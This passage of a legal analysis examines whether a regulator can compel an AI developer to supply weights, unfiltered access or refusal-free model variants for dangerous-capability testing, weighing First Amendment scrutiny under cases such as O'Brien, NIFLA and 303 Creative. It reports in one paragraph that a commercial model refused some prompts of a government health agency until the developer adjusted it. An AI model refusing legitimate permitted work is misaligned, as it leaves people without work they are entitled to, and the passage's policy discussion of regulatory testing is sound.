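The ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California is still a warning to regulators. If a regulator ordered a variant only from a developer that had criticised the regulator, the developer could claim retaliation even if training is not speech. An order would be easier to defend under a rule that covered every model above a set amount of computing power.

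FIRE also argued that national security does not lower the level of scrutiny, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs in that case wanted to teach designated terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully through international law. The Supreme Court refused to apply *O'Brien* because whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they said. But the government won, partly because the Court deferred to the government's judgement about terrorism. A well-supported order to test whether a model helps with biological weapons might likewise survive a demanding standard.

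### Narrower alternatives

Under strict scrutiny, the regulator would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. Oakmere could suggest the old checkpoint, the current model with its filters off, or a copy for the regulator's staff to modify. The last would damage the regulator's case most, because a regulator with the weights could train its own variant, just as California could have delivered its own message in *NIFLA*.

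A judge might also ask whether the regulator had tried to reach an agreement. Lin's order describes how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. A regulator that had not asked for similar help would have trouble proving that it needed to compel the developer.

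These alternatives matter much less under *O'Brien*. In *FAIR*, the military had other ways to recruit, but the Court held that it was enough that campus access made recruiting more effective. A regulator could make a similar case by showing that Oakmere's engineers would produce a more reliable variant than its own staff. That evidence might not satisfy strict scrutiny.

The wording of the law could affect which standard of scrutiny applies. Özden compares a ban on training a civilian AI to kill people with a rule that no civilian robot may kill a person. A manufacturer could obey the rule about robots by adding a physical lock or a software filter, without changing the values it had trained into the AI, so Özden expects that rule to avoid strict scrutiny. Even if retraining were the only way to comply with a neutral rule, Özden would expect intermediate scrutiny.

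Congress could similarly require developers to provide a way to measure a model's dangerous capabilities without interference from refusals. Oakmere could then choose whether to give the regulator its weights, arrange supervised access or build a variant. Having that choice would weaken its speech claim, because Oakmere would not have to train anything it objected to. However, it might choose the option least convenient for the regulator's testing.

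### Questions that could change the result

Gorsuch did not name a level of scrutiny in *303 Creative*, which creates a difficulty for the regulator. Özden notes that Gorsuch treated the ban on coerced speech more like an absolute rule, but thinks strict scrutiny was probably in the background. If the rule is absolute, even strong evidence of danger could not justify making a company create custom expression.

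| Unsettled question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is training a model partly speech? | Demands 5 and 6 need at least an intermediate justification | They probably need only a rational purpose, unless staff must write objectionable text |
| Does a refusal to help with weapons express an opinion? | Strict scrutiny becomes more likely for demand 5 | *O'Brien* probably applies |
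| Can an order compel speech if only officials will see the result? | Confidentiality gives the regulator limited help | Oakmere's claim probably fails |
| Does *303 Creative* ban compelled custom expression absolutely? | Oakmere wins on any variant that counts as its expression | The regulator can win with strong enough evidence |

Oakmere would probably lose on demands 1 and 2 whatever courts decide about these questions, because neither requires it to create a model. Its chances on demand 3 depend on whether courts extend *Moody* to filters on a private account. On demand 4, it would have to persuade a court that a developer has a right to stop the government from altering a private copy of its work.

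The regulator would probably win on demand 5, but only if courts treat refusals about weapons mainly as a safety feature and do not read *303 Creative* as an absolute rule that covers training. Even if courts did both, that would not protect an order under demand 6 that specified political opinions.
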